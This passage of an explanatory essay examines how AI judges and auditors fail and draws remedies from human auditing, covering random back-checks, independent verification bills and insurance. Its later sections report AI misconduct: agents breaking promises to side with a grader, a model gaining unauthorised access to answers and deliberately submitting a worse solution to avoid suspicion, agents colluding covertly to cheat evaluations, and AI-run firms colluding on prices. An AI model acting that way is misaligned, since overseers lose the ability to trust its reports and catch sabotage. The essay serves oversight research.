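A larger study from Meta, *Jagged Judges* (2026), supports the main finding. It tested nine leading models as judges of questions such as whether a text was toxic or an answer unsafe. When asked again with no new argument, the models changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. When another model argued with the judge for ten turns and adapted its arguments, between 62% and 91% of verdicts changed, depending on the task. Most changes were from right to wrong. The study deliberately used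 items that judges were likely to be unsure about, so these rates are also higher than a typical judge's would be.

The order of the conversation seems to be part of the problem. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user sent it as a reply than when the models saw both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made the reply more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong.

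### Pressure without arguments

AI auditors can also be very firm. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) gave nine current models the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Managers explained the gap with two customers' payment plans but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. The models usually reached the right figure. Someone then told them, without giving reasons, that their estimate was too high or too low.

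When the client's finance chief asked for a lower estimate, which would have made profits look better, the models lowered theirs in only 2 of 371 trials. Colleagues inside the audit firm had more influence. The six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the partner in charge said the estimates were too low, compared with 4% when a message only asked the models to confirm or revise them. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, almost always lowered their estimates when the partner asked them to.

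In some trials the finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor the model was assisting. The models then referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the finance chief mentioned an office move instead. The models differed more from one another when the partner hinted at a promotion. The GPT-6 models referred 72% of these cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang points out that the profession's ethics code explicitly covers job offers from clients but leaves hints from a superior to the accountant's judgment.

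These results are compatible with the persuasion experiment. The finance chief gave no reasons, whereas the audited model answered the auditor's specific objection. A client's opinion is also clearly not audit evidence under auditing standards, but there is no comparable standard for deciding whether a weakness in a model is serious enough to matter. An AI auditor may resist crude pressure and still give way to a reasonable-sounding argument about an unclear rule.

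### Letting an objection stand

*Who Audits the Auditors?* proposes a rule for this situation. Once an auditor objects that a requirement lacks support, it may approve only if the audited model supplies evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor openly withdraws the requirement and explains why.

The essay's author doubts that the rule would work well in general. Someone would have to decide in advance what counts as evidence, and a good argument can legitimately change a verdict without new facts, for example by analysing the old ones differently. The experiment did not test the rule.

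In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a stricter variant of this approach on two small open-weight models. A reviewing model could overturn a decision only by showing, in a record that software could check, that the decision broke a binding rule and that its replacement did not. On one set of tasks, reviewers without this restriction replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with worse ones, while reviewers with it replaced none.

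The restriction also blocked useful changes. On tasks about choosing public projects, some decisions obeyed the rules but were not the best available. Unrestricted reviewers found the best option in 51% of these cases with one model and 88% with the other, and the restriction prevented all of these improvements. The restriction works only with requirements that software can check. Software can check whether a project is over budget, but not whether poor support for small businesses should stop a release.

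### Auditing from other models' reports

An auditor can adopt someone else's conclusion even when nobody argues for it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain in which an AI agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one step, and an AI auditor had to identify that step. Each report could include a line naming the step its agent suspected.

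In about 60% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents, no agent named the faulty step. The auditor then found it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Given the original documents, the same auditor found it in 60.3%. Deleting only the line with the agents' suspicions raised its accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. But when the agents were right, the deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Whether to hide the agents' conclusions therefore depends on how often they are right, which a developer can estimate by planting faults in advance. In a second simulation, of software development, hiding the conclusions helped when they were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

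The auditor mostly passed on what the agents had told it. It never reported a fault in the 7,996 runs where there was none and no agent suspected one. When a GPT-4.1 mini agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company 34% of the time.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to leave a task to one another. If ten people see smoke in an office building, for example, each may assume that somebody else has called the fire brigade. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in AI agents by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all nine running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to one another.

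One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would average $1,445, and treating more would raise the average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times to see which the agents favored.

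Teams tended to favour saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

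Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. One change was to have a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Another was to have the manager write a specification, called a safety document, before dividing up the work.

| Gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Sepsis | News |
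|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

These are averages across the five models, and individual results varied a lot. Group chat helped only some models on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The safety lead worked well on the sepsis task but did almost nothing for the news task. Only the combination of lead and document was fairly reliable, and it still left part of the gap on the news task.

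To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. The differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis result and a weak one for the news result. Even the 84% does not prove cause, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

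In a related test, Arslan found that telling agents that responsibility was shared, instead of individual, did not reduce their warnings any more when six companies ran the chain than when one did. The test changed only the wording of the instructions, and every agent still had a duty to report problems. In the sepsis teams, by contrast, the manager had given each programmer a narrow job, and no one was responsible for checking the whole program. How the work is divided may matter more than what agents are told about responsibility.

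Srinivasan and colleagues also tried ten consulting tasks, some of them ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. When an ethics lead had authority over a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. A Claude model gave these scores and a second Claude model largely agreed, but models from one family may share a view of what is ethical. All the teams in the study ran on Claude models, so the results don't show whether teams of other models behave the same way.

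### Separating writers, checkers and critics

Another way to organise a team is to control what each member can see. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) built a system for writing documents in which a Composer writes a draft from source material, a Corroborator checks the draft against the sources, and a Critic judges how well it is argued. The Critic cannot open the sources, so it has to judge whether the text would convince a reader who has not seen them. The software enforces this limit, whereas a human reviewer could break a promise not to look something up.

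Waites used the system for 474 small writing tasks and completed 69% of them. The Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 drafts, or 52%, contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points out of 100, or 79% of the starting score.

In one case, the system had to write a literature review from a search record that contained only titles, names and short extracts. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. The Critic gave 28 points to a later draft that only listed the papers. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. This response scored 85, the usual score for acceptance.

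This is weak evidence that separating the roles caused the improvement, because the experiment included no comparison with a single model or with a team whose members could see everything. Nobody independently checked the Corroborator's verdicts in bulk. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of real quality control, but tossing a coin would also produce an even split. The design partly explains the rise in scores, because the system kept revising a draft until the Critic gave it a high enough score. Waites also describes the refusal as uninstructed, but the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

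The design is still sensible. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives better evidence that a judge given the sources finds more errors than one without them. But giving models different roles does not make them independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an AI auditor by who controls it, which components it shares with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Waites's checkers would get a low grade on shared components, since they and the Composer all ran on Claude 4.5 models and may make the same mistakes.

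### A simulated market for AI evaluations

Some questions about evaluators concern a whole market, which is hard to experiment on. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, with six AI developers, an organisation that tests their models, and the customers, investors, journalists and regulator who react to the scores. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator followed simple rules, and in others language models made their decisions.

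To study capture, the researchers turned the evaluator into a company that charged developers for each submission and gave those who paid early information about how new tests would be scored. A developer could also submit several versions of a model and publish only the best score, as happens in reality. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If ten versions are equally good and differ only by luck, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average.

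In 30 rule-based runs, capture raised the market's concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly) by 0.041. In two runs with language models, the index fell by 0.019 and 0.039. The two kinds of run suggest opposite conclusions about whether capture helps the largest developers, but neither result is firm. Chance alone would produce a change as large as the rule-based one about one time in five, and two language-model runs are too few to establish anything.

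The other main result held in both language-model runs. Capture widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction, as the researchers expected. This is less informative than it seems because they had built the advantage of submitting many versions into the simulation. The simulated evaluator never had to decide whether to favour a paying client, so these runs cannot show whether fees would make an evaluator lenient.

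Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and warn that language models may be repeating patterns from their training text instead of working out what a company would do. A model trained on accounts of Enron and the rating agencies might reproduce the capture they describe. Researchers would need to compare such simulations with real markets before using them to choose between policies.

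## Which remedies worked, and their counterparts for AI judges

Simulated markets can suggest how evaluators go wrong, but real institutions offer better evidence about what helps. They have used some remedies for decades, and researchers have tested a few of these in proper trials.

| Evaluator | Main failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company auditors | Incentive | Inspections by a public board | Moderate evidence that they help |
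| Company auditors | Incentive | Rotation | Moderate for individual partners, mixed for whole firms |
| Environmental auditors in Gujarat | Incentive and effort | Random assignment, fixed fee from a pool, back-checks, accuracy bonus | Strong for the package, weak for each part |
| Credit rating agencies | Incentive and blind spot | More competition | Moderate evidence that it made ratings worse |
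| State bank examiners | Incentive | A stricter second regulator with a say every time | Moderate |
| SEC examiners | Effort and blind spot | Rewards for whistleblowers | Moderate |
| Peer reviewers | Blind spot | Training | Good evidence that the effect is small and fades |
| Peer reviewers | Blind spot | Replication with much larger samples | Strong evidence that it exposes shared errors |
| Airport screeners | Effort | Planted images of weapons | Sound theory, little evidence about real threats |
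| Panels of AI judges | Blind spot | More judges | Strong evidence that they add little |

The best-supported remedies either changed what the evaluator gained from a favourable verdict or checked the verdict against evidence other than a second opinion. The remedy in Gujarat did both, since auditors no longer depended on the plants for work and engineers repeated the auditors' readings at the same chimneys. Random audits of Indonesian roads also relied on a physical check, though they tested officials rather than evaluators.

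Competition did harm when evaluators competed for business from those they judged. Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings where Fitch was a strong competitor, and New York garages with more rivals passed more cars. Competition from a rating agency paid by investors, however, seems to have made S&P's ratings less generous.

Disclosing a conflict of interest did little in some experiments, because people did not know how far to discount the advice. Publishing the data behind a verdict is more useful, provided somebody looks at them. Outsiders used published data to discover the invented car mileages that peer reviewers had missed.

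Second opinions often added little because the second evaluator thought like the first. Both of the SEC's teams assumed that Madoff's trades existed, and the votes of nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant did find more violations, partly because inspectors have different habits.

### Designs for AI judges

If a developer uses an AI judge to help decide whether a new coding model is ready for release, the team that built the model should not choose the judge, write its instructions or adjust it afterwards. Otherwise the team can keep making changes until it gets the result it wants, as banks did with the agencies' rating software.

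Even honest experimenting can inflate a score. A team that tries several judges and reports the highest score benefits from luck, as a developer does when it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. A separate group should choose the judge and finalize its instructions before anyone sees a score. That group's bonuses and promotions must not depend on the launch, which may be hard to arrange in a company rushing to release a model.

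With random assignment, nobody chooses the judge. For each answer, software would draw a judge from an approved pool without revealing which one to the model's team. In training, this should also reduce what a model gains by exploiting one judge's weakness, since a different judge may mark the next answer. But the judges in the pool must all be accurate enough and have different weaknesses.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* adapts a model from reliability engineering that shows why. Let g be the chance that every judge in a family misses a fault for the same reason, and q the chance that any one of them misses it for a reason of its own. The chance that k judges from the family all miss it is

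P(all miss) = g + (1 − g) · qᵏ

With g at 5% and q at 20%, each judge misses 24% of faults.

| Number of judges | All from one family | Completely unrelated, equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | Almost 0% |

The share of missed faults never falls below 5%, however many judges the developer adds from the same family. But real judges from different families are still somewhat related. According to the paper, even reviewers with nothing in common miss the same hard cases, and Gorbett and colleagues measured only a small benefit from mixing families.

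People can back-check an AI judge without using another model by repeating a random sample of its verdicts, and sometimes conventional software can do the same. For example, a developer can run tests on a program the judge approved, and a proof checker can go through every step of a mathematical proof the judge accepted, if the proof is written in a formal language. *Who Audits Whom* gives such software checks its top grade for independence from shared components, because software that never learned from data cannot have learned the judge's mistakes. But the check must measure what matters, since a program can pass every test and still delete a customer's files in a situation the tests leave out.

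The developer can use back-checks to reward the judge for accuracy in training, much as Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors. The reward has to allow for how rare faults are, as Rahman's contract does. If 2% of answers are faulty, a correct rejection should earn 49 times as much as a correct approval, so that a judge that approves everything gets only half the maximum reward. The back-checks have to be right, or the judge will learn the checkers' mistakes. The judge must also be unable to tell which answers count towards its reward.

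AI auditors sometimes dropped valid objections after the audited model replied. The developer should therefore store the judge's first verdict and reasons in a log that neither model can alter, before the judged model can respond. If the verdict later changes, a person can check whether new evidence or only a persuasive argument changed it. That person needs time to review the change and the authority to restore the first verdict.

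The log should also record how much the judge read. *Who Audits Whom* describes a verification service whose software stopped reading files at about 8.4 million bytes. Records from 74 addresses had exactly that length, so although they were genuine, they may have covered only the beginning of each file. Similarly, an AI judge that receives half of a long transcript can give an authentic verdict that covers only that half.

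A judge also needs a way to refer doubtful cases to a person. Kohli mentions a method called Trust-or-Escalate, which does this when a single model's confidence is low. Disagreement within a panel is another possible signal, but in Kohli's main test it would have sent people 681 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences and still missed 29 on which all nine judges agreed on the wrong answer. Escalation works only if a judge's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, so people should also see a random sample of confident verdicts. Referrals must be few enough for people to read them properly.

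### What 300 checks can show

If a judge's true error rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no error is

P(no error found) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For small error rates, the answer is about

e = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

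| Random checks, all without an error | Error rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below 10% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |

A random sample of 300 verdicts with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, whether it was drawn from 10,000 verdicts or a million. If the checkers find one error, they need about 475 checks in total to support the same claim.

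The rule assumes that the checkers recognise every error. If they notice only half, 300 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. The result also applies only to the version of the judge that the developer tested and the kind of work in the sample. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that findings about AI companies lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This approach would also suit back-checks of AI judges, because developers often update both judges and models.

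A useless judge can also have a low error rate. If only one answer in 1,000 is faulty, a judge that approves everything without reading it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 random checks with no errors. To find out whether the judge can recognise faults, the developer has to show it some by planting errors.

Random checks are weakest against rare, deliberate failures. Suppose an AI agent sabotages one task in 10,000 and the judge approves the work each time. A random sample of 300 tasks would have only a 3% chance of including a sabotaged one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. The claim that the judge's error rate is below 1% would be true, but one act of sabotage could do more damage than thousands of ordinary mistakes. Even 30,000 checks might find nothing if the agent behaved well whenever it expected a check, as KPMG did with the audits it knew the inspectors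 would examine.

The developer can improve the odds by checking dangerous tasks more often. If the agent can do serious harm in only 1% of tasks, such as those that delete data or change permissions, and all the sabotage happens there, then one in 100 of those tasks is sabotage. Using all 300 checks on those tasks would give a 95% chance of finding a case. But the developer has to know in advance which tasks are dangerous, and the agent must not be able to tell which ones people will check.

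### How many human labels a judge saves

Checks by people are expensive, so developers want to use as few as possible. One common method has the judge mark every answer and people mark a random sample, then uses the sample to correct the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People also mark 500 of them, and on those the judge passes 81% while the people pass 75%. The judge's pass rate is about 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate is 74%.

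The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from a small sample. How much it helps depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the human ones. At best, with plenty of answers that only the judge has marked, the number of human labels needed falls to

n(with judge) = (1 − ρ²) · n(without judge)

A correlation of 0.5 would save a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.9 about four-fifths.

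A judge often cannot save that much when it grades a model as good as itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

This limit matters most for the newest models, because a developer testing its strongest model may have no stronger one to judge it. The limit does not apply if the judge has something that makes it more accurate than the model, such as source documents the model never saw or tests the judge can run.

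### Who should audit AI developers?

Several of these designs need someone independent of the team whose model is being tested. The same issue arose on a larger scale in 2026, when American lawmakers and campaigners argued over who should choose and pay the organisations that audit AI companies.

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, proposes that the government license private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The government would decide which outcomes AI companies must achieve, competing IVOs would verify whether they do, and companies would volunteer for verification to gain trust and legal clarity. Fathom argues that governments cannot keep up with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves.

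The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, these are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending in committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January.

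Some parts of the bill follow the better precedents. An IVO would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The government could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This is a kind of back-check, but the bill does not require these assessments to be random or to come from a different IVO. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

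The developer would still choose and pay the IVO. The bill forbids tying an auditor's pay to the result of a separate yearly audit, which checks whether large developers follow their own safety policies. That stops the crudest abuse, but the auditor would still want the next year's contract. The bill leaves the detailed rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent. The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

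Connecticut already has a smaller scheme, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) explains that the state may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot running from July 2027 to June 2030. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and a way of measuring it. A company sued over injury or damage caused by its model could show the court its certificate, unless it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the changes the IVO required. The certificate would not count in cases brought by the state.

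The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. By then it may know whether companies took part and whether the IVOs followed their own procedures. It probably won't know whether the IVOs prevent rare disasters, because a few certified models without a disaster would be weak evidence, for the same reason that 300 clean checks are.

The strongest objection to these schemes is that IVOs would compete for developers' business and so have a reason to be lenient, much as the credit rating agencies did. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to get the assessment right.

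Insurers may also have more reason than individual companies to invest in safety. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gains only part of the benefit, while a company that insures the whole street gains most of it.

In one version of the proposal, Trout (2024) suggested a compulsory programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that pools AI companies' own money, enforces safety standards and has the companies review one another's incidents. Trout and Dattani work at the AI Underwriting Company. Companies that would have to pay for one another's accidents have a reason to be strict, but they may also share blind spots and prefer standards that are easy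 for all of them to meet.

Insurers are probably not ready for the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked good ways to verify customers' security. Some insurers are trying to withdraw from the AI market. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems.

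Even firms with their own money at stake can have blind spots. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost tens of billions of dollars on securities they had helped to create. The size of the policy and the insurer's own capital also limit its losses, so it has little reason to care whether a catastrophe costs ten times its capital or a hundred times. Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms, from which insurers can learn, than for the disasters the FRONTIER Act is about.

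The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than licensing or insurance. But the fee scheme would be voluntary, so a developer that wanted a friendly auditor could stay out. And Congress dropped a similar plan for rating agencies in 2010.

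Assigning auditors would not solve every problem. Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) points out that many people with the right skills get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction and a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors. The evidence for cooling-off periods is thin, but there is moderate evidence that the PCAOB's inspections helped. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. This could happen, for example, if a lenient certificate helped a company win in court.

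### Developers that choose their own AI judges

A developer usually has more control over its AI judge than a company has over its auditor, because it can choose the model, write the instructions, retrain it and decide whether to publish the result. *Who Audits Whom* proposes grading an audit on control, shared components and evidence, and using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. When a developer checks its own model with its own judge, the audit therefore gets a low grade, even if the developer uses models from several families and keeps perfect records.

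This matters less when only the developer relies on the verdict. A team choosing between two training methods wants to know which is better, so it gains nothing from inflated scores. The conflict begins when a good score helps a manager get a product launched, or when customers and regulators see the score.

For those verdicts, an outside body could hold the judge's instructions, draw the judge at random and choose which verdicts people check, and developers could pay into a common fund. Until such a body exists, a developer could publish its choice of judge before the test, report the results from every judge it tried and let an outside auditor choose which verdicts people check. Checking 300 items would take one person about two and a half weeks at 20 minutes each, or more than a working year if each item is a programming task that takes a day to review.

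## Where AI judges differ from human evaluators

Most of these designs come from human institutions and rely on an AI judge responding to checks, rewards and rivals roughly as a person would. Some differences between models and people make that doubtful, while others allow tests that nobody could run on a human auditor.

### Incentives that come from training

Gujarat's auditors wanted their bonus and American auditors fear losing their licence, but an AI judge has no salary, career or licence to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that incentive schemes have traditionally relied on human self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, so developers cannot simply copy performance pay. It adds that AI agents' problems often come from a lack of competence, which incentives are not designed to fix. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, however, that penalties don't depend on fear or pain, because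 an agent that steers towards a goal can respond to a penalty that gets in the way of that goal.

An experiment by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, supports the sceptics. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two government policies, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of the models' other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Pieces written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. But pieces written with a prompt urging the model to do well beat the ordinary versions 76.8% of the time.

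*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that telling a model how someone will measure its performance has little effect unless the task actually rewards that performance. Mentioning a bonus in an AI judge's instructions would therefore probably have much less effect than the actual bonus had in Gujarat.

Rewards in training change behaviour, but they may teach a model to please whoever gives the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task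 finished.

Each copy was then given a coding task that required a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version sided with the grader much more. The same trend appeared in choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set the grader against users, company leaders or European law, later versions followed the grader more. When the documents set two of those other three against each other, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so better learning from documents doesn't fully explain the trend.

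This was a single training run without safety training, on mostly short coding tasks, and the models were doing the work, not judging it. But a judge trained with rewards for accuracy would also be graded by whoever decides which verdicts were accurate. Suppose human checkers are wrong about 10% of the answers because they trust a confident tone. A judge that is always right gets 90% of the available reward, while one that always predicts the checkers' verdicts gets all of it. Training would favour the second judge, and back-checks by the same people would give it a perfect score.

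This makes accuracy bonuses a weaker remedy, but not a useless one. An auditor in Gujarat could have earned the bonus by predicting the engineers' readings, but the easiest way to predict them was to measure the smoke. Rewarding an AI judge for accuracy should work best where predicting the result of a check is as hard as judging properly. The developer should also keep some checks out of training and use different people or software to run them.

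### One flaw in every copy

A large audit firm employs thousands of people with somewhat different habits, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of one AI judge. Suppose a new trick would fool 2% of human auditors, and has a 2% chance of fooling a particular AI model every time. It would fool about 20 of 1,000 auditors, but either all or none of 1,000 copies of the model. The average number fooled is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all the copies fail together.

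Rotation and random assignment don't correct an AI judge's blind spots if the replacement is a copy of the same model, because it has the same blind spots. Even different models share many errors. Using copies also weakens the protection that human institutions get from an unusual employee who objects to what colleagues accept, as Carl Bass did at Andersen.

Back-checks are more informative for AI judges than for human auditors. In Gujarat, a check on one auditor revealed little about another, so every auditor had to be checked. When copies of an AI judge are identical and have the same instructions and types of work, 300 random checks are evidence about all the copies together.

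### Reputations that are easy to abandon

Moody's and Andersen took decades to build their reputations, and fear of losing them gave each firm some reason to be careful. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses what happens when an AI agent can drop its name and start again, including in online markets where software agents sell services. Under ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a customer's payment is held until an evaluator decides whether the work is good enough. Such an evaluator could build a good reputation and then sell a false verdict.

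In simplified form, cheating pays when

G > (V − V₀) + κ + s

where G is the gain from cheating, V the future income the current reputation should bring, V₀ the future income after starting again, κ the cost of restarting, and s a deposit that the agent loses if caught.

| Future income now (V) | After restarting (V₀) | Cost of restarting (κ) | Deposit (s) | Cheating pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
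| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 700 | 810 |

A deposit can deter cheating when reputation no longer does, but Gatta and colleagues point out that it also makes honest work more expensive. Using a deposit this way also assumes that somebody gains from cheating and cares about losing the money. For a judge that collects no fees, that would be its operator.

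*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents could inherit their creators' reputation, so that a new copy would not start with a clean record. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) similarly wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable, backed by records of which model did what. Without such measures, revoking an AI judge's licence would achieve little, because the operator could release the same judge under a new name. A good record would also mean little, because a new version may keep its predecessor's name but behave differently.

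The lack of a lasting identity also has an advantage. An AI judge that starts each case with no memory of the last one has no long relationships for rotation to break up. The model doesn't need cooling-off periods either, though the people who run it still might.

### Judges weaker than what they judge

Human institutions also often rely on evaluators who know less than the people they evaluate. The SEC examiners who visited Madoff knew less about options than he appeared to, but the agency could have sent specialists. A developer checking its newest model may have no stronger model to use as the judge.

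Training makes the gap more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues expect a model that pursues the approval of an easily fooled grader to produce work that only looks right. They cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

This weakens inspection by a single judge and strengthens the case for procedures in which two strong parties argue before a weak judge. Waites describes a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two agents arguing for different answers chose the six pixels, it identified 88.9% correctly.

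But every pixel in that experiment was genuine, whereas a model arguing about a computer program can misdescribe the program. AI auditors also dropped valid objections after hearing one side's argument. An opponent might have exposed the weak replies to those objections, or might only have given the auditors a second persuasive argument. Source documents and test results are safer aids for a weak judge than arguments are.

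### Copies that work together

Audit firms usually compete for clients, which gives each some reason to expose another's mistakes. Copies of one model have no such rivalry unless a developer creates it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations communicated without permission and coordinated to cheat.

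Models can also coordinate when their instructions make them competitors. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two AI-run companies repeatedly decided how much of several products to sell. The companies could raise their profits by dividing up the products instead of competing. They colluded severely in half the runs, although nobody had told them to. Some pairs combined models from different developers.

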